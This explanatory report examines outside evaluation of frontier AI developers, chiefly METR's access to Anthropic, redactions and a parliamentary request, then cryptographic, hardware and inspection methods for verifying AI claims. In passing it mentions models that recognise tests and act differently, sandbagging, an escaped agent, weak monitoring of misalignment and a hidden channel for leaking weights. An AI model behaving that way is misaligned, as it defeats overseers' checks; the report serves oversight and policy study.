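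春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that six METR employees can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk-assessment team. Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company supplied computers and office space and can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, responded that, besides access, evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat.

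OpenAI followed in November with agreements involving Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. These organisations have different strengths. For example, Apollo tests models for deceptive behaviour, while Goodfire studies their internal activity. Having several evaluators also makes a dispute with one less likely to end all outside scrutiny of a company, though the company could still divide the work so that no evaluator sees all of it.

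### How the terms compare

Four of METR's arrangements with Anthropic in 2026 differed a good deal in what METR could see and who decided what it could publish:

| Arrangement | What METR could use | Period | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, shared with three other companies | Internal models with raw reasoning, and non-public information | 16 February to 16 March | No company approval, but redactions and silent exit allowed |
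| Review of misalignment risks, published 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report | One short review | Anthropic could veto or redact, and did neither |
| Assessment of research acceleration, published 5 November | Internal data and about 15 interviews, but no direct use of unreleased models | 12 August to 29 October | METR controlled its conclusions, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence |
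| Employee-like access, announced 15 October | Tools and systems close to those of Anthropic's own risk team | Ongoing, according to the pledge | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions |

The review conducted under the strictest formal terms was the one with no redactions, probably because METR had seen only one document and quoted little that Anthropic wanted to protect. When METR had eleven weeks of access, it learned more that it could not publish. An evaluator with full access may therefore publish a smaller share of what it knows than one with almost no access, while still telling the public more.

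A company's veto can affect a review even if the company never uses it, because evaluators may soften harsh findings that they expect the company to block. The text of the 20 October review shows little sign of this.

### Agreeing with the conclusion and rejecting the evidence

METR had already contradicted Anthropic publicly in May, in a review of part of the company's February risk report (METR, 2026). Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but found that the report's evidence did not establish this.

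Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR thought the survey revealed little about the overall risk because it had too few participants, its answer options were too coarse, and its questions were badly framed. The company had also counted one missing answer as a "no". If none of the 15 employees in a small survey reported a dangerous ability, for example, the true share of staff who would report one could still be as high as 18%, with 95% confidence. METR also objected that AI could speed up research enormously and dangerously before automating it completely.

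METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based only on the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field. The lack of public reports is useful evidence when many outsiders use a model, but it would be of almost no use for a model that never leaves the company.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reached a similar verdict on 20 October. METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models had been low in July, as the company claimed. But it based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and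 was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public version would have formed too favourable an impression. This is fairly direct evidence that privileged access can change an evaluator's conclusion and that redactions can mislead readers about the overall picture.

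However, Jurkovic and colleagues based the review solely on the internal risk report, without the access Anthropic had announced five days earlier. They could judge whether the company's argument followed from its stated facts, but had little way to check those facts.

### Measuring how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating

METR had much better access when it assessed how much AI is already speeding up the development of better AI, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). If each model helps build its successor, outsiders have less time to examine one generation before the next arrives.

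METR's evaluation at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny. The staff examined benchmark results, headcount, AI use and the computing power used in training. As Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, they worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected.

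Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. A year's work would produce what used to take nearly 16 months at the low end of that range, and three years at the high end. Those are very different situations for anyone trying to regulate the company.

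The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score has risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions, for example about how task difficulty is distributed, gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

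When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the difference could arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. Anthropic also had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which could make the later rise look larger than it was. The benchmarks are also becoming less informative as newer models approach the maximum score.

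METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration but stressed how uncertain this was. Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure.

### What Anthropic told the public and what it told METR

A companion review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), compared these findings with the company's August claims. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from models that existed on 15 July were low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning.

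In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that the speed-up from AI was significant but less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the company was less certain in the private version. It gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but said that an overall speed-up of more than two seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

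The public statement was accurate about the central estimate, but it gave readers little idea of how close the company thought it was to the threshold. A reader could reasonably have imagined a figure of 1.3 or 1.5. An audit that checked only whether each published statement was true might have passed it.

The two reports' estimates are not quite comparable. Anthropic described how much AI had sped up its research, while METR's headline figure covers all causes of faster improvement. If the rate has doubled and AI supplies 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate, which is still less than double. The disagreement is therefore smaller than it looks from the headlines, and is mostly about how to communicate uncertainty.

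### What readers can check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the November assessment. METR says it could freely state its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could also tell readers that redactions had been made and whether important findings depended on them, a right that the pilot had guaranteed much less clearly.

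METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table describes the missing evidence only in general terms. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing evidence covers key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (gains from better methods using the same computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

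A table like this helps readers judge which conclusions deserve caution, but not whether METR interpreted the hidden evidence correctly. That matters because, by METR's account, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them.

| Conclusion | What an outside reader has to go on |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores are rising about 1.9 times as fast as before | A published estimate, its interval and the results of other assumptions |
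| Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast overall | The benchmark estimate, plus METR's judgement of evidence that includes redacted material |
| AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration | METR's subjective estimate and some accounts from staff |
| Growth in training computing power is not the cause | Mainly METR's word, since the company treats such figures as sensitive |
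| How Anthropic divides its computing power between abilities and safety | No finding, because the company dropped the planned check midway |

Most of these conclusions would be fragile by Seth and Sankarapu's definition because another independent party could not reproduce them, but they still have some value as evidence. Under Bayes' rule, readers should change their beliefs in response to METR's statement to the extent that METR would have said something different if the evidence had supported the opposite conclusion. Its criticisms of Anthropic in May and October are good reasons to believe that it would, since they show that METR will report bad news, but they don't show that it interpreted this evidence correctly.

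Anthropic withdrew the check on computing power before METR had reached any conclusion, so the withdrawal is not evidence of a bad result. But it is still informative, because a company that claims to give safety high priority would benefit from having an outsider confirm it, and readers now know that Anthropic chose not to. If Anthropic could have exited silently, as the pilot allowed, they might never have learned that a check was abandoned.

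### Reasons to redact and reasons to publish

Anthropic says it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. According to Brinsa, co-founder Sam McCandlish defended them on the same grounds but accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. The argument has some force on safety as well as commercial grounds. If AI development is already going too fast, publishing an account of how one company doubled its speed could accelerate it further.

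Safety and commercial reasons call for the same redactions, so a company that cared only about its lead over competitors could give the same explanation for them. Readers can't tell which motive decided a doubtful case, and the company judges its own claims.

Evaluators can also lose secrets. Earlier in 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. But each additional organisation that holds a frontier developer's secrets gives thieves another target, so the case for wide private access is weaker if evaluators cannot afford strong security.

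Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes the opposing case. Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face report but was writing in a personal capacity, gives three reasons for evaluators to publish as much evidence as they can:

- Companies mostly learn about each other's safety methods from public documents, since social and legal obstacles make private sharing between competitors difficult.
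- Scientists outside the industry, who gain much less from speed, can contribute to safety standards only if they know what is happening.
- Readers can tell a careful evaluator from an overly friendly one only if they can see how the evaluator reached its conclusions.

The last reason applies to embedded evaluation. A company could hire a lenient evaluator, and the public would have trouble noticing if the evaluator published only a verdict. Cotra accepts that some redactions are necessary and that even the Hugging Face report left out METR's prompts and code.

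Cotra also doubts that outside investigators should mainly audit companies' claims yet, because most of the claims are too vague to confirm or refute. She thinks investigators should instead produce new evidence about open questions, as scientists do. METR has now done some of both. In its May and October reviews it checked an argument that Anthropic had already written, and in November it investigated a question itself. The reviews found gaps in Anthropic's reasoning, but only the November work could have produced a number that the company had not supplied.

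### A parliamentary request for the missing evidence

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of Britain's House of Commons has tried to see what METR saw. Its chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for the full, unredacted assessment on 27 November. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused on 4 December. White wrote that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers' work, but conceded that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

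Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but argued that the company could still show it privately to a parliamentary committee. Byrne also wrote that the refusal reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Giving the committee a confidential copy would address most of the argument about competitors, as long as the committee could keep it secret. But politicians do leak, and committee members would need technical advisers to understand estimates of algorithmic progress. Anthropic could reduce both problems by letting a few members and an adviser read the report on its premises. Commons committees have a formal power to call for documents but little practical means of forcing a company to hand over records it keeps abroad.

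For the moment, METR has the evidence and no authority over the company, while the committee has public authority and no evidence.

### How independent embedded evaluators are

Before the October terms appeared, Gyges rejected the whole plan, arguing that METR was too close to Anthropic, had too few staff, and had only powers that the company could revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

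One member of the team that worked on the November assessment had been offered a job at Anthropic and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. These steps reduce the risk of bias but don't remove it. Such conflicts will probably recur, because few people understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them and AI companies want to hire the same people.

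Money seems to be a smaller problem. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, although it used free computing credits from the company, mostly to analyse data. In August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it does not need fees from the companies it examines.

Two and a half people working full time for eleven weeks put in roughly 1,100 hours, more than four times what the auditors had in the UK sandbagging game. Those auditors examined only five models and still got most of them wrong. Six people with continuing access can do more, but they have to follow a company that builds many models and runs millions of agent sessions. They will have to check a sample, and Anthropic's employees will know far better than they do where to look.

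The hardest objection to answer is that the company can revoke the evaluators' power. The law gives bank supervisors their position, so a bank cannot dismiss them. Anthropic, by contrast, can refuse a request, drop part of an assessment or decline to renew the arrangement, and METR notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Amodei's comparison with banking therefore fits the evaluators' access better than their authority.

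Some of this could change without a new law. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, has proposed minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency, which would let an evaluator refuse weak terms without seeming unusually difficult. A contract could run for a fixed period that the company cannot cut short, and could require the evaluator to list every request the company refused and a third party to review disputed redactions. A company could still decline to sign, but it would have to do so before knowing what the evaluator would find.

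A company can also benefit from preparing for outside scrutiny. The fourth incident described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) was discovered because the company was collecting transcripts to share with METR.

### What staff can tell an evaluator

Employees often know things that aren't written down. An embedded evaluator who talked to OpenAI's security responders in late June might have heard about the agents' message board before the attack.

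METR's interviews at Anthropic show both the value and the weakness of interview evidence. According to Brinsa, one researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they now tried far more. This explains how AI might speed up research, which a benchmark score cannot do. Another employee thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the acceleration, which partly contradicts METR's view.

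Staff were much less reliable when estimating amounts. In informal polls on the office messaging service Slack, they estimated on average that the most capable internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A person can write code 12 times faster and still wait a week for a training run to finish, so a company whose staff work that much faster might improve its models only twice as fast.

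Employees may also speak cautiously if their employer arranged the interview. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. After this became public that year, OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them.

Companies have a legitimate reason to restrict what staff reveal. An employee worried about safety might publish technical details that help an attacker or a competitor, and might be wrong about the danger. The law usually deals with this by protecting reports to particular people. The EU's AI Act extends existing EU whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for telling the state Attorney General, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company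 about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A responder investigating an escaped agent would probably qualify, but an ordinary engineer who came across the same evidence by chance might have to rely on general employment law. The statute does not list outside evaluators among the people employees can safely report to. Unless a company promises not to punish staff for speaking to its embedded evaluators, an employee who knows about a hidden fault may be safer reporting it to the Attorney General than to an embedded METR researcher.

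## Records that can be checked without full disclosure

Anthropic refused to show a parliamentary committee the evidence behind METR's assessment because it feared that competitors would learn from that evidence. Some technical designs reduce this conflict between checking and secrecy by letting a checker confirm a specific claim without seeing the secret material behind it. Ordinary software has used the simplest of these designs for years, but most of the others exist only as prototypes or on paper.

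### Logs that reveal alterations

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32-byte hashes. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a hash.

In a hash chain, software calculates each new link from the latest log entry and the previous link. A simple rule can stand in here for SHA-256, which is too long to work through by hand. Suppose each event in the welfare agency's log has a number. Starting from a link of 0, the software multiplies the previous link by 7, adds the event's number and keeps the last two digits as the new link.

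| Entry | Event | Number | Original link | Link after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | System recommends stopping the payment | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | Official opens the file | 45 | 29 | 29 |
| 3 | Official approves without reading the hospital letter | 30, changed to 31 | 33 | 34 |
| 4 | System stops the payment | 77 | 08 | 15 |

Someone at the agency later changes entry 3 to make it look as if the official read the letter. This changes link 3 from 33 to 34, which changes every later link too. An auditor who holds the original final link, 08, recalculates the chain, gets 15 and knows someone has altered the log.

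The toy rule is easy to beat, because changing entry 4 from 77 to 70 would bring the final link back to 08. Nobody knows how to find such a compensating change with SHA-256. But the agency could still alter an entry and recalculate the whole chain, so the auditor needs a copy of the final link that the agency cannot change. For example, the agency might have to send the final link to a court every night.

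To check one entry in a chain, the auditor has to see every later entry and recalculate its link. A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, is left. A million entries need 20 rounds of pairing, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. To confirm one entry, the auditor combines its hash with its neighbour's, combines the result with the neighbouring hash at the next level, and so on up to the root. This takes 20 neighbouring hashes, or 640 bytes, and the other 999,999 entries stay private.

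Building a Merkle tree takes little computing time. *NanoZK* (2026), a design for checking language models, reports that one SHA-256 hash takes about 192 microseconds. At that rate, building a tree over a million entries would take between six and seven minutes. The technology is also mature. Since 2013, public logs based on Merkle trees have recorded the certificates that browsers use to identify websites.

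These structures reveal alterations, but not events that nobody logged or entries that were false from the start. If the agency's software never records what was on the official's screen, its log will still pass every check. Verma and colleagues list the lack of effective logging among the obstacles to auditing AI, and hashing doesn't remove that obstacle. An auditor can find omissions only by comparing the log with a second source, as METR did with the message board and the transcripts.

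A hash can't restore a deleted file. If the agency erases its logs after the legal minimum period, the entries are lost even though the root survives. A claimant who kept an exact copy of an entry could still prove it was genuine, provided the agency had kept the neighbouring hashes.

### Proving a claim about a secret model

A company can also commit to a specific version of its model before an audit without revealing the model's weights. It publishes a commitment, a short value calculated from the weights and a secret random number. The company cannot later pass off different weights as the ones it committed to.

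A zero-knowledge proof then shows that a statement about the committed weights is true without revealing anything else about them. A common illustration involves a red ball, a green ball and a colour-blind friend who doubts that they differ. The friend hides the balls, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. Someone who sees the colours can always answer correctly, while someone who is guessing has about a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row. The friend becomes convinced that the balls differ but still doesn't know which is red.

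Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, apply this to audits of language models:

1. The auditor chooses what to measure and which scores are acceptable.
2. The company commits to the model's weights.
3. Only then does the auditor choose the test texts.
4. The company runs the model on them and returns the score with a proof.
5. The auditor checks the proof without seeing the weights.

The order stops the company from adjusting the model to suit the test. In the welfare case, the auditor could send two sets of invented claimants who differ only in nationality, and the supplier would prove how far the model's scores for the two sets differ. Ordinary black-box tests allow fairwashing, in which a provider serves customers a biased model but shows the auditor a fair one. A commitment prevents this if the supplier also has to prove that its daily recommendations come from the committed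 weights.

The proof covers one score on one set of texts, and Liang and colleagues warn against treating it as a broader guarantee of a model's safety or origin. The proof also does not solve evaluation awareness, because a model whose weights are fixed by the commitment can still recognize a test and behave differently outside it.

### What the proofs cost

Until recently, such proofs were far too slow for large models. *DiFR* (2025) collects earlier figures, shown here beside the newer ones. A token is a word or part of a word.

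| Method | Size of model | Time to produce the proof | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose compiler, cited in *DiFR* | 7 billion parameters | 2,646 seconds | One token |
| zkLLM, cited in *DiFR* | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds, plus 986 for the commitment | One pass through the model |
| Liang and colleagues | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds | The main operations in one pass over 512 tokens |

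Extrapolating from the zkLLM figures, *DiFR* estimates that an answer of 2,000 tokens would take about 23 days for commitments and 18 days for proofs. This probably overstates the time needed, because a company can reuse its commitment to the same weights and could check a finished answer in one pass instead of proving each token separately. Even several minutes per answer would be too slow for a chatbot, though it might be acceptable for a decision to stop someone's benefits.

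The figure of 131 seconds also calls for caution, because Liang and colleagues timed the operations separately, on artificial data, and added up the results. Nobody has yet timed a complete proof. The timings also come from a graphics processor that no one else was using, and the researchers saw slowdowns of up to 70 times when it was shared. Checking a proof takes the auditor less than half a second.

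Committing to the weights took between 124 and 142 seconds per billion parameters. If that rate held for a trillion-parameter model, the commitment would take about a day and a half on one such processor, and the company would need to do it only once per model.

Proving how a company trained its model is much harder. Liang and colleagues report that an earlier system, Kaizen, needed 882 seconds to prove a single training step for an image classifier with only 10 million parameters. At that speed, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take 2.8 years. Cryptography can therefore help check claims about a model's scores, but it is still of little use for claims about training data, which developers disclose least about.

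*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs less computation but gives less certainty. The company puts every intermediate value of a calculation into a Merkle tree. The checker picks one output at random, verifies that it follows from the values that fed into it, then picks one of those values at random and repeats the check until it reaches the input. An earlier version that checked single values at random failed because two different models are often similar in their early layers.

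This reduces the company's work from minutes to milliseconds. In experiments on an image classifier and a language model with 7 billion parameters, the test always detected when the model had been swapped for one that behaved very differently, and several attempts to forge the intermediate values failed. But a small change to the model might go undetected, and the method reveals some of the model's internal values. It suits a supplier that handles many requests and faces a penalty if caught, because each extra check makes repeated cheating riskier.

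None of these proofs establishes that the input was true, so they would not expose a clerk's failure to record a claimant's visit.

### Chips that vouch for what they ran

In hardware attestation, a chip uses a secret key installed by its manufacturer to sign a statement containing the hash of the software it has loaded. A checker verifies the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved software. Passing both checks shows that something holding a genuine key loaded that software, but not that the software is any good or that the company has no other chips doing something else.

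A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that hides programs and data even from the computer's owner. An auditor can send in a program, the company can supply secret data, and only the agreed result comes out. For example, Anthropic could let a second evaluator run a program in an enclave that recalculates METR's redacted estimates and releases only the totals. This takes much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, because the chip runs the program normally. But using an enclave does not prove that the company supplied the real data, and an auditor who is allowed too many queries can work out the secret data from the results.

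Both techniques are on the market. Baker, Kulp and colleagues note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that some versions are already common in AI chips because they protect customers from hackers. The nonprofit OpenMined has piloted an enclave with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, using a small public model and public test data in place of secret ones. The pilot showed that the procedure works, but a company risks much more when it puts its best model in the enclave.

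The main weakness of relying on secure enclaves is that the organisation under audit usually owns the machine. In 2018, researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel's enclaves with an attack called Foreshadow. In October 2025, another team announced TEE.fail, which steals secrets from newer Intel and AMD enclaves using equipment that costs less than $1,000 and connects to the computer's memory. The stolen keys can also help someone fake the protection on Nvidia's AI chips. Attacks like TEE.fail require physical access, which is hard for a remote hacker to get but which a company already has in its own data centre.

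A manufacturer could also build a flaw into the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. A domestic auditor might trust Nvidia, but a rival government probably would not.

### Checking another state's data centres

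Governments that want to verify an AI agreement have to check whether a state's declared computing obeys the rules and whether the state is hiding other computing. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence.

| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep traces of their work for confidential analysis | States may distrust the supplier, and old chips may need replacing |
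| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Inspectors compare power use with computing records and rerun samples of the work | It needs new sensors and a separate trusted computer cluster |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
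| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies between accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | States use spies and intercepted communications | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The layers are meant to fail independently. If two layers each missed 30% of violations for unrelated reasons, together they would miss only 9%. But a government that gave the forbidden work to a few loyal people would weaken all three staff-based layers at once, so the technical layers matter most against a government determined to cheat. Yet Baker and colleagues expect that it will be possible to circumvent the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that verification is probably feasible, but that most methods need years of development.

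Physical inspection of data centres is ready to use now, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), but it takes a lot of labour and cannot monitor a site continuously. An inspector can count the chips in a building without learning what those chips computed before the visit.

Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device to fill this gap. It sits on the cables between a data centre and the outside world, hashes everything that passes, and gives the foreign inspectors only the hashes. The inspectors later pick some hashes, and the state must produce the matching data inside a secure facility that checks it without showing it to them. As with the welfare files, a random sample of a few thousand will probably catch at least one false record if one in 1,000 is false, however much traffic there was. Neither side has to trust the other's electronics, because passive optical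 splitters let both observe the same signals.

Nobody has built the full device, but Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. The design has two large gaps. It detects results leaving the building but not forbidden work that stays inside, and a state could hide data in the small random variations of a model's answers. At roughly 0.1 bits per token, a cluster of 200,000 processors running at full capacity could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the model's calculations exactly repeatable would close most of this channel.

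Monitoring the cables of a known data centre does not reveal hidden ones elsewhere. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue that as the computing power needed for a violation falls, detecting hidden chips is the first part of verification to fail. Satellites reliably find facilities that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 advanced chips, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI has located the buildings that house about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It has traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. The other 4.5 million include 1.12 million that it attributes only to China as a whole. Epoch looked only for large sites and used only public sources, so a government with spies and inspectors would do better.

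New chips are easier to track because few companies make them. TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced processors, three firms make the memory they need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored building. An agreement signed today would still have to account for the millions of chips already sold.

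### What nuclear inspectors lost in Iran

The usual model for such an agreement is the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors combine accounts of declared material with site visits, environmental samples and satellite images. Between visits, cameras and seals show whether anyone has moved or changed what the inspectors last counted. The agency calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge".

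In February 2021, Iran stopped implementing its 2015 nuclear deal and no longer allowed many of the inspections under it. In June 2022, it removed all the deal's surveillance and monitoring equipment. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency then lost continuity of knowledge about how many centrifuges Iran was making and had in stock, and about centrifuge parts, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate. The report adds that "it will not be possible to restore" this knowledge.

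Inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants, where they counted more than 20,000 installed centrifuges, but they could not tell how many others Iran had made and stored elsewhere. According to the Jerusalem Post, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said in 2021 that lack of access to a single workshop at Karaj had prevented the agency from fully restoring its monitoring.

The second loss came in June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites and the inspectors left. The IAEA estimated that Iran then had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60%. Al-Monitor (2026) describes that level as a short step from the roughly 90% used in weapons. A year later, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) said the agency could not provide any information on the stockpile's "current size, composition or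 whereabouts". Satellite images had shown regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex where Iran stored some of the most enriched uranium, but they did not show what the vehicles carried.

By November 2026, Iran had still not let inspectors return to the bombed sites, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The IAEA also did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran had declared the day before the bombing began.

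The two losses differ in how far anyone can repair them. If Iran gives access, inspectors can weigh and sample whatever uranium they find, although some may be buried. But they cannot now film what happened in the workshops between 2022 and 2025. A state that switched off monitoring in its data centres for three years would leave the same kind of gap, because new cameras would record only what happened after they were installed.

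### Where the comparison with AI fails

Nuclear inspectors can tell from uranium itself whether it has been enriched, and a swab can pick up traces of its handling years later. But a chip that has trained a forbidden model looks the same as one that has answered customers' questions. Cankaya and colleagues point out that the uses of computing power are also far more mixed than those of nuclear material, so finding a large amount of it proves little about anyone's intentions.

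The threshold for concern also falls over time as better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given AI ability, whereas the amount of uranium needed for a given bomb design stays the same. A site too small to matter when governments sign an agreement could later become dangerous without adding any chips.

AI inspectors would also start without the agency's main advantage, a baseline. The IAEA could state Iran's stockpile to a tenth of a kilogram as of the day it lost access. It could also report that Iran was refusing inspections. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could treat such refusals as a sign of a violation. But no international body has a comparable inventory of AI chips or models, or a right of entry that a state could be reported for denying.

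The hardest difference to overcome is that a model's weights can be copied. If someone removes uranium from a store, less remains, and inspectors who return after a gap can measure the shortfall. Copying weights leaves the original intact, so returning inspectors could find every chip in place and every file matching its old hash, and still not know whether a second copy was running somewhere else.

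## Rules for when a claim cannot be checked

Inspectors will never be able to fill some gaps in the evidence. Someone still has to decide what an AI system may do and who pays if it causes harm. Rules can settle both in advance, so that the consequences of missing evidence do not automatically fall on the person who lacks it.

### Delegating only what the records support

*Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) argues that a bank should give an AI agent only as much authority as the bank can later account for, a limit it calls the "authority ceiling". An agent that summarises a loan application needs few records, because a person makes the decision. An agent that refuses the loan needs enough records for an examiner to work out its reasons and rerun the decision months later. If the records do not support the authority the bank has granted, the bank can improve the records or reduce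 the authority.

The records have to include the model itself. Han trained a simple credit-scoring model, then retrained it with more data, as lenders often do. The two versions were almost equally accurate but gave different results for 23 of 1,937 applications. The old version gave one applicant a score of 0.5580, above the 0.55 cut-off for refusal, and refused the application. The new version scored the same applicant 0.5488 and referred the case to a person. An auditor with only the new version could not reproduce or explain the refusal. A bank that rents its model from a supplier may be unable to keep the old version, in which case Han advises delegating less or running a model locally.

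Keeping this evidence takes storage, computing power and staff time, and makes systems harder to change. Han calls the resulting loss of speed, flexibility and scope the "verifiability tax".

### A payment limit that falls with the logs

Suppose a bank's AI agent makes 2,000 payments a day, and the bank will accept at most €500,000 a day in payments it could not later reconstruct. The bank assumes the worst, that every payment with an incomplete record was as large as the agent was allowed to make. It therefore sets the limit on a single payment at €500,000 divided by the daily number of incomplete records, up to a maximum of €50,000.

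| Payments with incomplete records | Number a day | Most the agent may pay without approval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 | €50,000 (the maximum) |
| 1% | 20 | €25,000 |
| 5% | 100 | €5,000 |
| 20% | 400 | €1,250 |

One day a supplier's update stops the software from recording, in one case in 20, what the agent looked up. The limit falls from €50,000 to €5,000 that night, before anyone knows whether any payment was wrong. If 160 payments a day exceed the new limit and each takes ten minutes to check, the bank needs almost 27 hours of staff time a day until it repairs the logs, so it has a good reason to repair them quickly.

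The bank should count payments from the payment network's records, not from the agent's own log. The agent must not be able to change the limit, and the log should be tamper-evident. A daily total for each recipient would stop the agent from splitting a large payment into small ones.

A lower limit also sends more work to reviewers, who may start approving payments without reading them. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends minimum review budgets for safety-critical decisions. For example, if a welfare official needs six minutes for each case and has seven hours a day, the system should send that official at most 70 cases a day, and the rest would have to wait.

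### Testing the ceiling and the tax

Han presents the authority ceiling and the verifiability tax as propositions and has not tested either. The experiments with credit models show how a bank can lose the ability to reproduce a decision, but not how banks respond when this happens.

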